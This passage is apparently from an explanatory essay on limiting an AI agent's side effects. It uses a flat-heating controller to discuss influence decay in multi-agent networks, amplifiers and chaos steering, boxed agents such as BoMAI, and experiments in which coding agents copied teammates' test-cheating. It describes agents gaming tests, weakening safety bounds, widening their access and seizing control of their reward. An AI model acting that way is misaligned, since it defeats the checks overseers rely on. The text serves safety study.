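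This calculation works only for identical flats in a straight line. A cruder one works for almost any building, including those with staircases and walls of uneven thickness, as long as the shares that each flat takes from its neighbours add up to no more than 0.8. In the row, each flat's excess is 0.4 times the sum of its two neighbours' excesses, so it is at most 0.8 times the larger of them. The largest excess at distance $d$ or more is therefore at most 0.8 times the largest at distance $d-1$ or more. Ten flats away, the bound is $10 \times 0.8^{10}$, or about 1.07 degrees, which is more than a hundred times too high.

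Both bounds get worse as the share taken from each neighbour rises from 0.4 towards 0.5:

| Share from each neighbour | Factor per flat | Excess in flat 10 (°C) | Crude bound for flat 10 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 3.49 |
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.33 | 8.17 |
| 0.499 | 0.94 | 5.31 | 9.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The share is exactly 0.5 when no heat escapes outdoors ($\beta = 0$). The effect then doesn't fade with distance, so every flat in the row eventually becomes ten degrees warmer. Flat 10 takes roughly 1,100 steps to warm by five degrees, and flat 20 takes four times as long.

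The table also shows that reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.004, which a good layer of insulation on the outside walls might do, makes the effect on flat 10 over a hundred times larger. An agent that can order insulation, or persuade the tenants to keep their windows shut, can therefore weaken the bound without touching its heater. The checker should use the lowest $\beta$ that the agent could bring about, not the one measured during the inspection. The bound is also proportional to the ten degrees in flat 0, so it holds only if there is a cap on how hot the controller can make its own flat.

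Small effects can add up to a large total if they reach enough places. The row has only two flats at each distance, so its total stays finite. In a network where each person has three further contacts, an effect that halves with every link reaches three times as many people at each link, so the combined effect at each distance is half as large again as at the one before. The total can also be infinite when influence fades more slowly than exponentially. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies networks in which the dependence between agents falls only polynomially with distance $d$, for example as $1/d^2$. On a city grid, the number of places at distance $d$ grows in proportion to $d$, so an effect that falls as $1/d^2$ has an infinite total if the grid is infinite. If that effect started at ten degrees, it would still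 be a thousandth of a degree a hundred places away, whereas one that halves with every place would be far too small to measure.

### When the neighbours react

The other flats have been passive so far, but their tenants have their own thermostats and respond to the warmth. The exponential decay property covers networks of this kind, in which every node is an agent with its own state and actions. Qu, Wierman and Li defined it in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* so that each agent could learn from its own neighbourhood alone. Discounting alone is enough to give the property, so it holds even in their example of an epidemic that may eventually infect everyone. Each person's chance of infection in that example depends on how many of their contacts are infected.

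They also prove a faster rate for systems that forget their past. Suppose that, from any starting state, the probabilities of a node's state and action after $t$ steps are within $c'\mu^t$ of their long-run values, for some $\mu$ below 1. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The decay property then holds with

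$$\rho = \gamma\mu, \qquad c = \frac{2c'\bar r}{1 - \gamma\mu}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ the largest reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\mu = 0.8$ and $c' = 1$, changes ten links away can move a node's long-run reward by at most about 0.93, whereas discounting alone allowed about 90. However, the property compares two starting points and then keeps every agent's policy fixed. A heating controller acts at every step, so a checker has to add up the effects of all its actions.

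Removing the discount gives a better test of whether the disturbance itself fades. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) scores agents by their average reward over unlimited time, so a late effect counts as much as an early one. It proves that, if interactions between agents are weak enough, disturbing one agent's state affects the states of other agents exponentially less the further away they are. Its simulations also found this decay in many randomly generated networks. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), which studies how such agents learn, still relies on this theorem for locality.

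*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) explains the weak-interaction condition with a matrix $C$. The entry $C_{j \leftarrow i}$ is the most that changing agent $i$'s state can shift the probabilities of agent $j$'s next state, measured in total variation. If every row of the matrix sums to less than 1, influence fades with distance. This is the same reasoning as the crude bound of 0.8 per flat, with probabilities in place of degrees.

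Earlier work made this matrix easier to handle by assuming that agents might do anything. Chakraborty and colleagues separate what the environment does from what the agents do:

$$C \;\le\; H = E^{s} + E^{a}\,\Pi$$

$E^{s}$ measures how strongly one agent's state directly affects another's next state, $E^{a}$ measures how strongly its actions do, and $\Pi$ measures how sharply agents' choices react to changes in state. In the paper's example, agent 2 copies agent 1's last action. The older test rates the link between them at the maximum strength. But if a change in agent 1's state shifts the probabilities of its actions by at most 5%, it also shifts the probabilities of agent 2's next state by at most 5%.

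The formula also includes routes of influence that a wall plan would not show. If the tenant in flat 3 controls a heater in flat 30 and turns it down whenever flat 2 feels warm, then flat 2 affects flat 30 in one step. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) quantifies a related effect. If agents react to anything up to $\kappa_\pi$ links away, its basic argument gives a decay factor of $\gamma^{1/(\kappa_\pi + 1)}$ per link. For agents that watch four links in each direction, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 0.998, a decay of only about 0.2% per link. According to the paper, proving faster decay requires separate bounds on how strongly places influence each other and how sensitively the agents react.

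Agents can be made less reactive by making their choices more random. A *softmax* policy gives actions with higher scores a higher probability, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how much the scores matter. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that $\Pi$ is at most $L/(2\tau)$, where $L$ is the most that a change of state can move the scores. Raising $\tau$ therefore makes the network more local but the agents worse at their jobs. When $\tau$ falls to zero, the agents always take the best-scoring action, so a tiny change of state can flip their choice and the guarantee may fail. For example, a thermostat might switch fully on at 19.9 degrees and fully off at 20.

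The older, more pessimistic test is the right one for the controller under inspection, though. A bound that depends on $\Pi$ holds only while agents follow the policies assumed for them, and a safety case has to allow for the controller following some other policy. The finer formula suits the tenants better, because a checker can observe their habits and they have no reason to defeat the bound.

Their other improvement replaces the row sums with the *spectral radius* of $H$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, which is never bigger than the largest row sum. For

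$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

the second row sums to 1.2, so the older test fails. But agent 1 influences agent 2 and gets nothing back, both eigenvalues are 0.6, and ignoring everything more than ten links away costs an error below 0.01. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a spectral radius of 0.5, an error of 0.01 takes a neighbourhood of about 7 links, against roughly 458 from discounting alone.

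A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that effects are small at any particular distance. Suppose that influence passes through layers of ten agents, and each agent is influenced with weight 0.6 by every agent in the layer before. No influence flows back, so the spectral radius is zero. But the weights of all the paths from one agent to another five layers on add up to $0.6 \times 6^4$, or about 778, which is useless as a bound because no probability can change by more than 1. The theorem still holds because it includes a constant that can be as large as necessary for the network. A checker who wants to protect one particular flat should therefore add up the weights of the paths to it instead of relying on the spectral radius alone.

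### How precisely an agent can steer distant events

All these bounds require knowing how strongly things affect one another. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved a bound that requires much less knowledge. It concerns the number of *bits of optimisation* an agent applies to some part of the world, which measures how far the agent narrows down what happens there. Suppose a marble in a box is equally likely to land in any of 16 slots. Tipping the box so that the marble must land in one of 4 slots halves the number of possibilities twice, which counts as two bits. In general, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\|Q)$ between the actual distribution $P$ and a *reference distribution* $Q$, which describes what would have happened without the optimisation.

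Let $M_0$ be the agent's outputs and let $M_1, M_2, \dots$ be successive layers of the world, each affected by the agent only through the one before. For the controller, $M_0$ is its heater settings and the later layers could be the temperatures of the whole row at later times. The world outside the agent works the same way in both cases, so the probability of $M_{i+1}$ given $M_i$ is the same under $P$ and $Q$. The divergence for two neighbouring layers together splits in two ways:

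$$D(P_{i,i+1}\|Q_{i,i+1}) = D(P_i\|Q_i) + 0$$

$$D(P_{i,i+1}\|Q_{i,i+1}) = D(P_{i+1}\|Q_{i+1}) + (\text{a term that is never negative})$$

In the first line, the zero is the difference between $P$ and $Q$ in how layer $i+1$ depends on layer $i$. In the second, the extra term is the average difference in layer $i$ once layer $i+1$ is known. Comparing the two lines gives

$$D(P_{i+1}\|Q_{i+1}) \le D(P_i\|Q_i)$$

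so the number of bits can only stay the same or fall as effects travel outwards. One commenter pointed out that this is a textbook result from information theory, related to the second law of thermodynamics. The same commenter noted that the layers must come in causal order. They must also leave no route around them: if the controller can message the tenants, the messages belong in $M_0$ too.

Suppose the controller makes 30 on-or-off choices, and the reference is a controller that tosses a fair coin for each. Every sequence then has a reference probability of $2^{-30}$, so choosing one for certain takes 30 bits, and no strategy can use more. If random choices would cause a distant event with probability $p$, making that event certain takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. When $p$ is below $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, this is more than 30 bits, so the controller cannot make the event certain, however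 well it plans. More directly, the random controller picks the best sequence with probability $2^{-30}$, so no sequence can make an event more than $2^{30}$ times as likely as random choices do. An event with $p = 2^{-40}$ can therefore reach a probability of at most $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand.

Another commenter thought this was trivial, because an agent that selects from a list of random possibilities cannot get anything that was not on the list. The commenter's more serious objection was to the choice of reference. A video game character stands still when its player walks away, rather than acting as if someone were pressing random keys. If the reference is an agent that does nothing, any other output has probability zero under the reference, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. This is a problem for safety, because doing nothing is the usual baseline for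 side effects. A random reference gives a finite number but compares the agent with something that may itself be dangerous. If one option in one of the 30 choices overloads the fuse, a random controller blacks out the row half the time, and an agent that does so on purpose has used one bit.

A designer could instead use a trusted older controller as the reference and require the new one to stay within, say, 30 bits of it. But the divergence is an average, so it allows rare, extreme departures. If $q$ is the chance that the new controller causes an event and $p$ the chance that the trusted one does, the theorem gives roughly $q \log_2(1/p) \le 31$. If $p = 2^{-1000}$, the trusted controller would in practice never cause the event, but the new one could still cause it about 3% of the time. Limiting how much more likely any single output may become would avoid this, and the 30 coin tosses provided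 such a limit.

Even with a good reference, the theorem limits how precisely an agent can steer, not how much harm it can do. A commenter gave the example of sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligent AI that reshapes the world. A short program contains few bits, so this counts as little optimisation. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the sender could not choose the new AI's goal without using more bits. That is true, but the AI could do great harm even if the sender did not choose its goal. The theorem allows for such cases because the server and everything else that could enlarge the effect are also present under the reference. Most side effects do not need precise steering either, since there are many more ways for a vase to be broken than for it to be whole.

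### What an observation can unlock

A designer might also try to limit an agent by limiting what it sees. Wentworth conjectured that each extra bit an agent observes allows it at most one extra bit of optimisation. This holds in a simple case where the outcome is 0 if the agent's action matches a coin flip and 1 if it does not. Seeing the coin increases the agent's control over the outcome from zero to exactly one bit.

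But the conjecture is false. Wentworth's counterexample is a channel that carries a million bits if the sender supplies the right 50-bit password and otherwise outputs zero. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds once in $2^{50}$ attempts, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has observed the password controls a million bits. In another example, a channel passes an $n$-bit number only if it is even or only if it is odd, depending on a hidden coin flip. An agent that doesn't know the result of the flip gets about $n/2$ bits through on average, and one that does gets $n-1$. For a thousand-bit number, observing that one bit adds almost 500 bits of control.

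The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, a 2004 result from control theory, seems at first to contradict this:

$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X; A)$$

Here $\Delta H$ is how much an agent reduces the entropy of its environment, or the uncertainty about the environment's state. $I(X;A)$ is the information that the agent's action carries about the starting state, and $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction that an agent could achieve without observing that state. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ requires at least one bit of information. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, emphasizes that the blind agent can choose its starting conditions. In the password case, it may therefore assume that the password is already known, so the million bits are included in $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ and the inequality holds but does not restrict any agent.

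The theorem does restrict an agent in the tutorial's example of a hostile environment. The environment is in one of 32 states, labelled by five-bit strings. If the agent names the right string, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 at random. A blind agent can never reduce the entropy, so $\Delta H_{\text{blind}} = 0$. An agent that turns 16 equally likely states into one removes four bits of entropy, so its actions must carry at least four bits of information about the starting state.

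Hiding information from an agent limits its control only if none of the hidden bits is a key. For the controller in flat 0, the temperatures of the other flats are probably harmless to reveal. Revealing the password to the building's central heating system could be harmful, even though the password is shorter than an hour of temperature readings.

### Does the world contain most changes by itself?

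Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues that influence is local by default because the world divides naturally into a hierarchy of subsystems, such as molecules, cells, organisms and countries, and changes in one seldom matter much to the others. The immune system may destroy a cancerous cell before the person notices anything. A new mayor has little effect on politics in the next city and may have none on international affairs. Ruthenis adds that an agent with a good model of the world would recognize these divisions, so the effects of a plan aimed at one subsystem would mostly stay inside it unless the agent deliberately tried to affect more.

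Ruthenis was answering *Could there be "natural impact regularization" or "impact regularization by default"?*, a question on LessWrong whose author had reached a similar view by considering how capable agents solve problems. Such an agent divides a large goal into smaller ones, and a solution to one part is useless if it ruins the others. Someone solving a Rubik's cube, for example, needs moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place. A powerful agent would therefore often look for precise ways to make a narrow change instead of using brute force.

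The question's author did not think this guarantees safety, because an agent can still damage anything it doesn't need. For example, the controller has a reason to protect the wiring in flat 0 but not the paint in flat 3. The cube is also an unusually favourable case, because every piece is part of the goal.

Ruthenis's examples and everyday experience suggest that most changes stay contained. But neither provides a number like the 0.4 in the row of flats, and an average over ordinary changes is weak evidence about the changes a capable agent would choose. Some cancers do kill, and a single death matters more than the thousands of abnormal cells the immune system caught. The argument gives a checker reason to expect that a local model will often be accurate, and perhaps some idea of where to draw the model's boundaries, but the checker still has to calculate the effects that cross them.

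Ruthenis also disagreed that agents would prefer precision. To change a large environment through a small output, an agent has to start a chain of events that grows on its own, and its predictions have to stay accurate throughout because it can no longer control what happens. Such a plan fails at the first surprise. An agent that can output more at each step can correct its mistakes as it goes, so an agent has a reason to widen its output channel. For example, the controller in flat 0 might ask the landlord for access to the other heaters, and it could truthfully describe this as a way to save energy.

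## Finding the systems in which small effects grow

A landlord can refuse to hand over the other heaters, but Ruthenis also described a chain of events that grows on its own, without anyone's permission. An *amplifier* is a system in which a small effect grows as it spreads, such as the weather, a self-copying program or a rumour. Any bound that relies on fading influence assumes that the agent can't reach an amplifier, so a checker has to look for amplifiers before trusting the bound.

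### Below one and above one

Suppose that each affected party goes on to affect $R$ others on average. One initial effect then leads to $R$ more, those lead to $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, counting the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

The sum is 5 when $R$ is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When $R$ is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and growth stops only by chance, through intervention or when too few parties are left to affect.

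In the row of flats, each flat passes on 0.4 of its excess warmth to each of its two neighbours, so $R$ is 0.8. When the controller holds flat 0 ten degrees above its baseline, four of those degrees come back from the flats next door and the heater supplies the other six. Multiplying six by $1/(1-R)$, which is 5, gives 30, and this matches the ten degrees in flat 0 plus the 20 found earlier for all the other flats. $R$ cannot exceed 1 for heat leaking through walls, because a flat loses the heat it passes on. It can exceed 1 for a rumour, because a tenant who passes on a rumour still has it.

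Some starting points can have much larger effects than the average. Suppose that in a large town, one person in 125 forwards every message to 100 random people and everybody else forwards nothing. $R$ is again 0.8, so a message that starts with a random person reaches five people on average. The chance that it reaches 500 or more is at most 1%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above five. But a message that the agent starts with one of the forwarders reaches about 501 people on average. The agent might also raise $R$ by writing a catchier message, and an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the average reach. The checker therefore needs to know the worst starting point and the highest $R$ that the agent could bring about.

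### Why weather forecasts run out

In a chaotic system, the thing that grows is the difference between two versions of the same world. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in the 1960s, and it became known as the butterfly effect. If two versions start a distance $\delta$ apart and the gap grows at rate $g$, the gap after time $t$ is roughly $\delta e^{gt}$. A forecast that starts with an error of $\delta$ is therefore useful until the error reaches some tolerable size $\Delta$, at time

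$$T = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If errors double every day, a forecast whose starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable size stays useful for about ten days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten more days.

The real atmosphere limits prediction more than this formula suggests. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less prediction time than the last, and even a vanishingly small error reaches full size after a finite time.

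Researchers have long put the resulting limit on weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge that figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They optimised the starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model, which cut its average error at ten days by 86% and gave useful forecasts beyond 30 days. Starting conditions this good are hard to get in advance, so the result is more about how far ahead a forecast could be useful than about how to make one.

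A checker who looks for amplification by running a learned weather model twice, from slightly different starting points, may also see much less of it than the atmosphere would produce. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI models trained on realistic weather data are sensitive to their starting conditions but lack the full butterfly effect. They blame the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. In a toy system where they could include motions at every scale, errors in a model trained on the coarse data grew at about one eighth of the true rate. The version of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, that steps forward one hour at a time came closer to realistic error growth than the 24-hour version, but its forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

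### If the weather changes anyway

When the tenant of flat 0 opens a window, the escaping warm air eventually changes where storms form. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital describes how this affects an agent penalized for its distance from the baseline. The agent's ordinary work already changes next year's weather about as much as anything could. Deliberately sending a hurricane to a particular city adds little to the penalty, because the air molecules would have been far from their baseline positions anyway, so the penalty barely discourages it. The agent might even have a reason to build a weather-control system, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

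Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only effects predictable in advance should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who ends up voting for Alice instead of Bob partly because the breakfast was apricots rather than biscuits. Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is large, but many small things could have changed the result of such a close election, and nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would help. Alice's chance of winning was, say, 50% with or without the AI. If the AI had understood the voter well enough to choose apricots for that purpose, her chance would have risen to nearly 100%, and the AI would have been penalized for the change. They add that an AI's difficulty in predicting chaotic events helps here, because it separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

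*Low impact agency* reaches the same view with the example of lifting a finger, which alters the weather and delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and history changes. No usable impact measure can count such effects, and the review notes that moral philosophers face the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky asks whether this reply would allow an agent to release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. Suppose the poison kills one person in 10,000 in a city of a million. Each resident's risk rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but the city can expect about 100 deaths. So the harm is predictable if the impact measure includes totals as well as effects on individuals.

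However, one of Armstrong and Levinstein's own formulas would miss the poison, because it takes only the largest change in the probability of any single complete description of the world. If a description names everyone who dies, any particular list of 100 random victims is unlikely, so no single probability changes much. Adding up the changes over all descriptions would catch the poison, because the combined probability of descriptions with roughly 100 poisonings goes from nearly zero to nearly one.

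The case is harder when the agent doesn't know the substance is poisonous. It then predicts no deaths and receives no penalty, so it has a reason not to find out. *Low impact agency* describes a related incentive. The agent measures impact with its own world model, so it can lower the penalty by changing the model. Whether an effect counts as predictable should therefore depend on the best forecast available to the checker as well as the agent's own.

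Lindner and colleagues argue that impact penalties push even an honest agent with an excellent world model towards doing nothing, because it can predict how ordinary actions will change chaotic surroundings. All its actions therefore carry about the same large penalty, as they did when the penalty counted affected variables. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent starts work, it still gives the agent no reason to be careful.

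Lindner and colleagues think this matters most when the surroundings are sensitive to *typical* actions, which the agent needs for many tasks, such as moving about. If only an atypical action such as firing a weapon has chaotic effects, a penalty that discourages it does little harm. They expect the problem to grow as agents get better at prediction. They don't recommend making agents predict less well, since an agent needs to foresee side effects to avoid them. A coarser description of the world doesn't solve the problem either, because chaos also changes coarse features, such as whether it rains. Someone still has to specify in the penalty that a hurricane is worse than a shower, which requires some of the judgements about harm that the designer wanted to avoid.

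### Steering with small nudges

An agent disturbs a system when it makes the system's future differ from the baseline, and steers it when it brings about a chosen future. Opening a window disturbs the weather, but steering the weather requires knowledge. Ruthenis argues that causing a large change through a narrow output requires both a process that grows and accurate forecasts over its whole course. This argument therefore applies only to steering.

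In a system where small effects grow, the effect of a single nudge grows at about the same rate as the error in the agent's estimate of the present state. A nudge much smaller than that error therefore stays much smaller, and it changes the odds of any chosen outcome only slightly. An agent that can keep observing and nudging has more influence over the outcome.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested this in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, using Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963. The model's state loops around one of two regions, shaped like the wings of a butterfly, and switches between them at irregular times. The controller had to keep the state on one wing. One run of the model represented nature, and the controller could observe it only through measurements taken every eight steps. These had random errors of about 1.4, and the controller used them to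 estimate the state to within about 0.32. It then made three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any of them switched wings, the controller nudged the nature run at each of the seven steps before the next measurement. It calculated the nudges from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

Each setting had 40 trials, each lasting 8,000 steps, or a little over 100 loops. A trial succeeded only if nature stayed on one wing throughout. Random nudges were ineffective, and trials with forecasts shorter than 2.5 loops rarely succeeded, probably because a switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop. With four-loop forecasts, nudges of just over 0.04 to a single variable were effective, which is about 3% of the measurement error and an eighth of the controller's uncertainty about the state. Nudges of 0.02 were usually too small. Many of the small nudges failed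 to change the switch they were aimed at, but leaving those out made the control much worse, so their effects must have accumulated.

Other toy models give similar results. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), nudges of at most 0.055 kept a Lorenz system out of an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger system that the controller could only partly observe.

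In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues extended the experiment to a realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. They used a method that Sawada had first tried on Lorenz's model in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024). Every hour for 72 hours, the controller received noisy measurements, made 100 one-hour forecasts and removed water vapour from the air just above the sea. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

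They tried six settings that allowed changes in progressively fewer places, and all but the most restrictive weakened the storm. Changing less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time could be enough, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean. The interventions would still be large, because removing that much vapour would mean cutting evaporation from the sea surface by a quarter to a half. They simulated one storm and did not measure how often the method would succeed.

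Sawada and colleagues criticise earlier "perfect model" studies for letting the controller know how the weather would otherwise develop, even beyond the point where forecasts fail. Their own controller and Miyoshi and Sun's had no such knowledge, but both made forecasts with the same equations that produced "nature", which no real controller could do.

AI weather models greatly reduce the computation needed to find suitable nudges. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used the model GenCast to look for changes in wind and temperature that would reduce extreme rain 12 hours later. Over 219 events from 2022, the weakest setting cut rain in the target area by 31% on average and the strongest by 85%. In the cases they mapped, the nudges had the side effect of increasing rain in neighbouring regions. For comparison, they ran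 an existing attack designed to fool weather models. It removed 95% of the rain, often with no increase nearby, which suggests that it was exploiting faults in the model. Their nudges also worked in GraphCast for examples from India and Brazil, and partly for one from Japan. They have not yet tested the nudges in a physics-based model, where such changes might quickly fade.

Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, propose using small, well-timed nudges against real disasters. Huang and colleagues report first experiments in the AI model Aurora, with nudges applied days before the peak of an event. ASU News' *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of turning Hurricane Sandy (2012) harmlessly out to sea. The missing butterfly effect is a reason for caution about all results from AI weather models. If small errors grow too slowly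 in a model, they will make the weather look easier to forecast, and so easier to steer, than it really is.

Ruthenis seems right that steering needs good forecasts, but an agent that can look again and correct itself doesn't need to forecast the whole course of events. Each correction can also be small, so a cap on the size of each output is weak protection near a chaotic system. Limiting how often the agent can observe the system and act on it may protect more.

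### Messages, copies and other agents

People and software can amplify an effect without it weakening over distance. Suppose the controller can message tenants' phones, and it truthfully tells the tenant of flat 1 that the heating may fail tonight. If everyone who hears this tells two neighbours who haven't, all 81 flats know after six rounds, and flat 40 may hear as early as flat 2. If the tenants all turn up their heaters while they still can, they may blow the shared fuse. A cap on the controller's own heater setting would not prevent this.

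Programs that copy themselves can spread in the same way, and so could machines. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that paints every car pink with tiny machines, which go on replicating after the cars are done. People noticing their pink cars is also a consequence, but a harmless one, and he looks for a way to separate the two without first deciding which consequences are bad. $R$ helps with this, because the machines have an $R$ above 1, while someone who notices a pink car doesn't usually cause any more pink cars. However, news of a cure for cancer would also spread with an $R$ far above 1. A reviewer can therefore use $R$ to decide which consequences to review first, but still has to judge whether they are harmful.

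AI agents that read each other's work can also amplify small effects, and this kind of amplification has been easier to study in controlled experiments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade. Most of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

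Of these agents, 7% cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a record of teammates' work in which a cheat had passed the tests and been labeled "accepted". In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A safeguard that catches a bad action but leaves it visible to other agents may therefore fail to stop it from spreading.

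Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for several rounds and saw the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and none of the submissions had an "accepted" label. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose by about 40% per round, from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

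Some of the networks were grids, and others had randomly rearranged links. On the grid, only 60 other agents are within four links of the planted cheater, which put a hard limit on its influence during the experiment. With random links, up to 186 agents can be within three links. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the grids, which is consistent with influence spreading further through random links, although the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

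Not all of the growth came from copying, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest agents fail may have prompted some of them to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are therefore better evidence of contagion than the comparison between neighbours. These experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, so other kinds of misbehaviour may spread more or less easily.

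How far the cheating spread also depended on which agents saw it. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A checker who tests the agent alone would learn little about $R$, because $R$ depends on the other agents and on what they can see.

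### Signs of an amplifier

A reviewer can look for these signs without knowing what the agent intends:

- Whatever is spreading stays with the party that passes it on. This is true of messages, files and instructions, but not of heat.
- Each affected party affects nearly one other on average, or more. A figure just below 1 is also a warning, because the agent may be able to raise it.
- A few parties have far more contacts than the rest, and the agent can choose where to start.
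- Most of the damage in past incidents came from a handful of very large ones.
- Two runs of a detailed simulation start almost identically and then drift apart. A model trained on coarse data may not show this.
- Many parties respond to the same switch or signal, such as a shared fuse or an "accepted" label.
- Nothing removes old effects. Messages don't expire, for example, or rejected work stays in a shared record.
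- The agent can observe the system and act again while an earlier effect is still growing, which may let it steer what it would otherwise only disturb.

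## Isolating the agent and removing its reason to affect the outside

An agent in a sealed room cannot start a rumour or release a self-copying program while the seal holds. But a capable agent whose goal depends on something outside will look for gaps, and it may find one that the designers missed. Some researchers therefore also design the agent so that nothing it could do outside would help it reach its goal.

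### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns which actions bring it reward, and it works in separate episodes:

1. An operator sits down in a room with the computer and starts an episode, which locks the door.
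2. BoMAI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining round earns a reward of zero.
4. The operator leaves, and only now can anything BoMAI wrote affect the world. By this time BoMAI has received all its rewards for the episode.

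BoMAI chooses its text only to maximise the reward for the current episode. It might be able to persuade the operator to help it seize power, but the operator could only start after leaving the room, when that episode has no reward left to gain. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no such cut-off. If it took control of the world, it could take control of its own reward, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable one would do so.

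The operator is in the room to score the agent's work, not to act as a guard, because nobody knows how to write a program that scores tasks such as proposing a good research agenda.

BoMAI also has to explore in order to learn, so a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions in some episodes. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it. This probability falls towards zero because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a reader asked why BoMAI doesn't explore by itself. Cohen answered that the cleverer exploration methods make an agent too curious. Such an agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this isn't "a weird cheat code".

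### Reading incentives off a diagram

Tom Everitt and co-authors made this kind of argument precise with *causal influence diagrams*, influence graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if it could get more reward by controlling $X$ directly. For a single decision, this requires a chain of arrows from the decision through $X$ to a reward the agent is trying to increase.

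The controller in flat 0 has such an incentive to affect flat 1. Four of the ten extra degrees in flat 0 come back from the flats next door, so a warm flat 1 makes the controller's task easier. A controller that plans far ahead might therefore have a reason to get the tenant of flat 1 to keep the windows shut.

BoMAI's diagram has two main routes from its text to a reward. In the first, the text affects the operator in the room, who then types a number as the reward. In the second, the text affects the outside world once the door opens, and the outside world affects rewards after the operator next comes in. These later rewards belong to other episodes and BoMAI is not trying to maximise them, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world. It does have one on the operator's state of mind, which is part of the first route.

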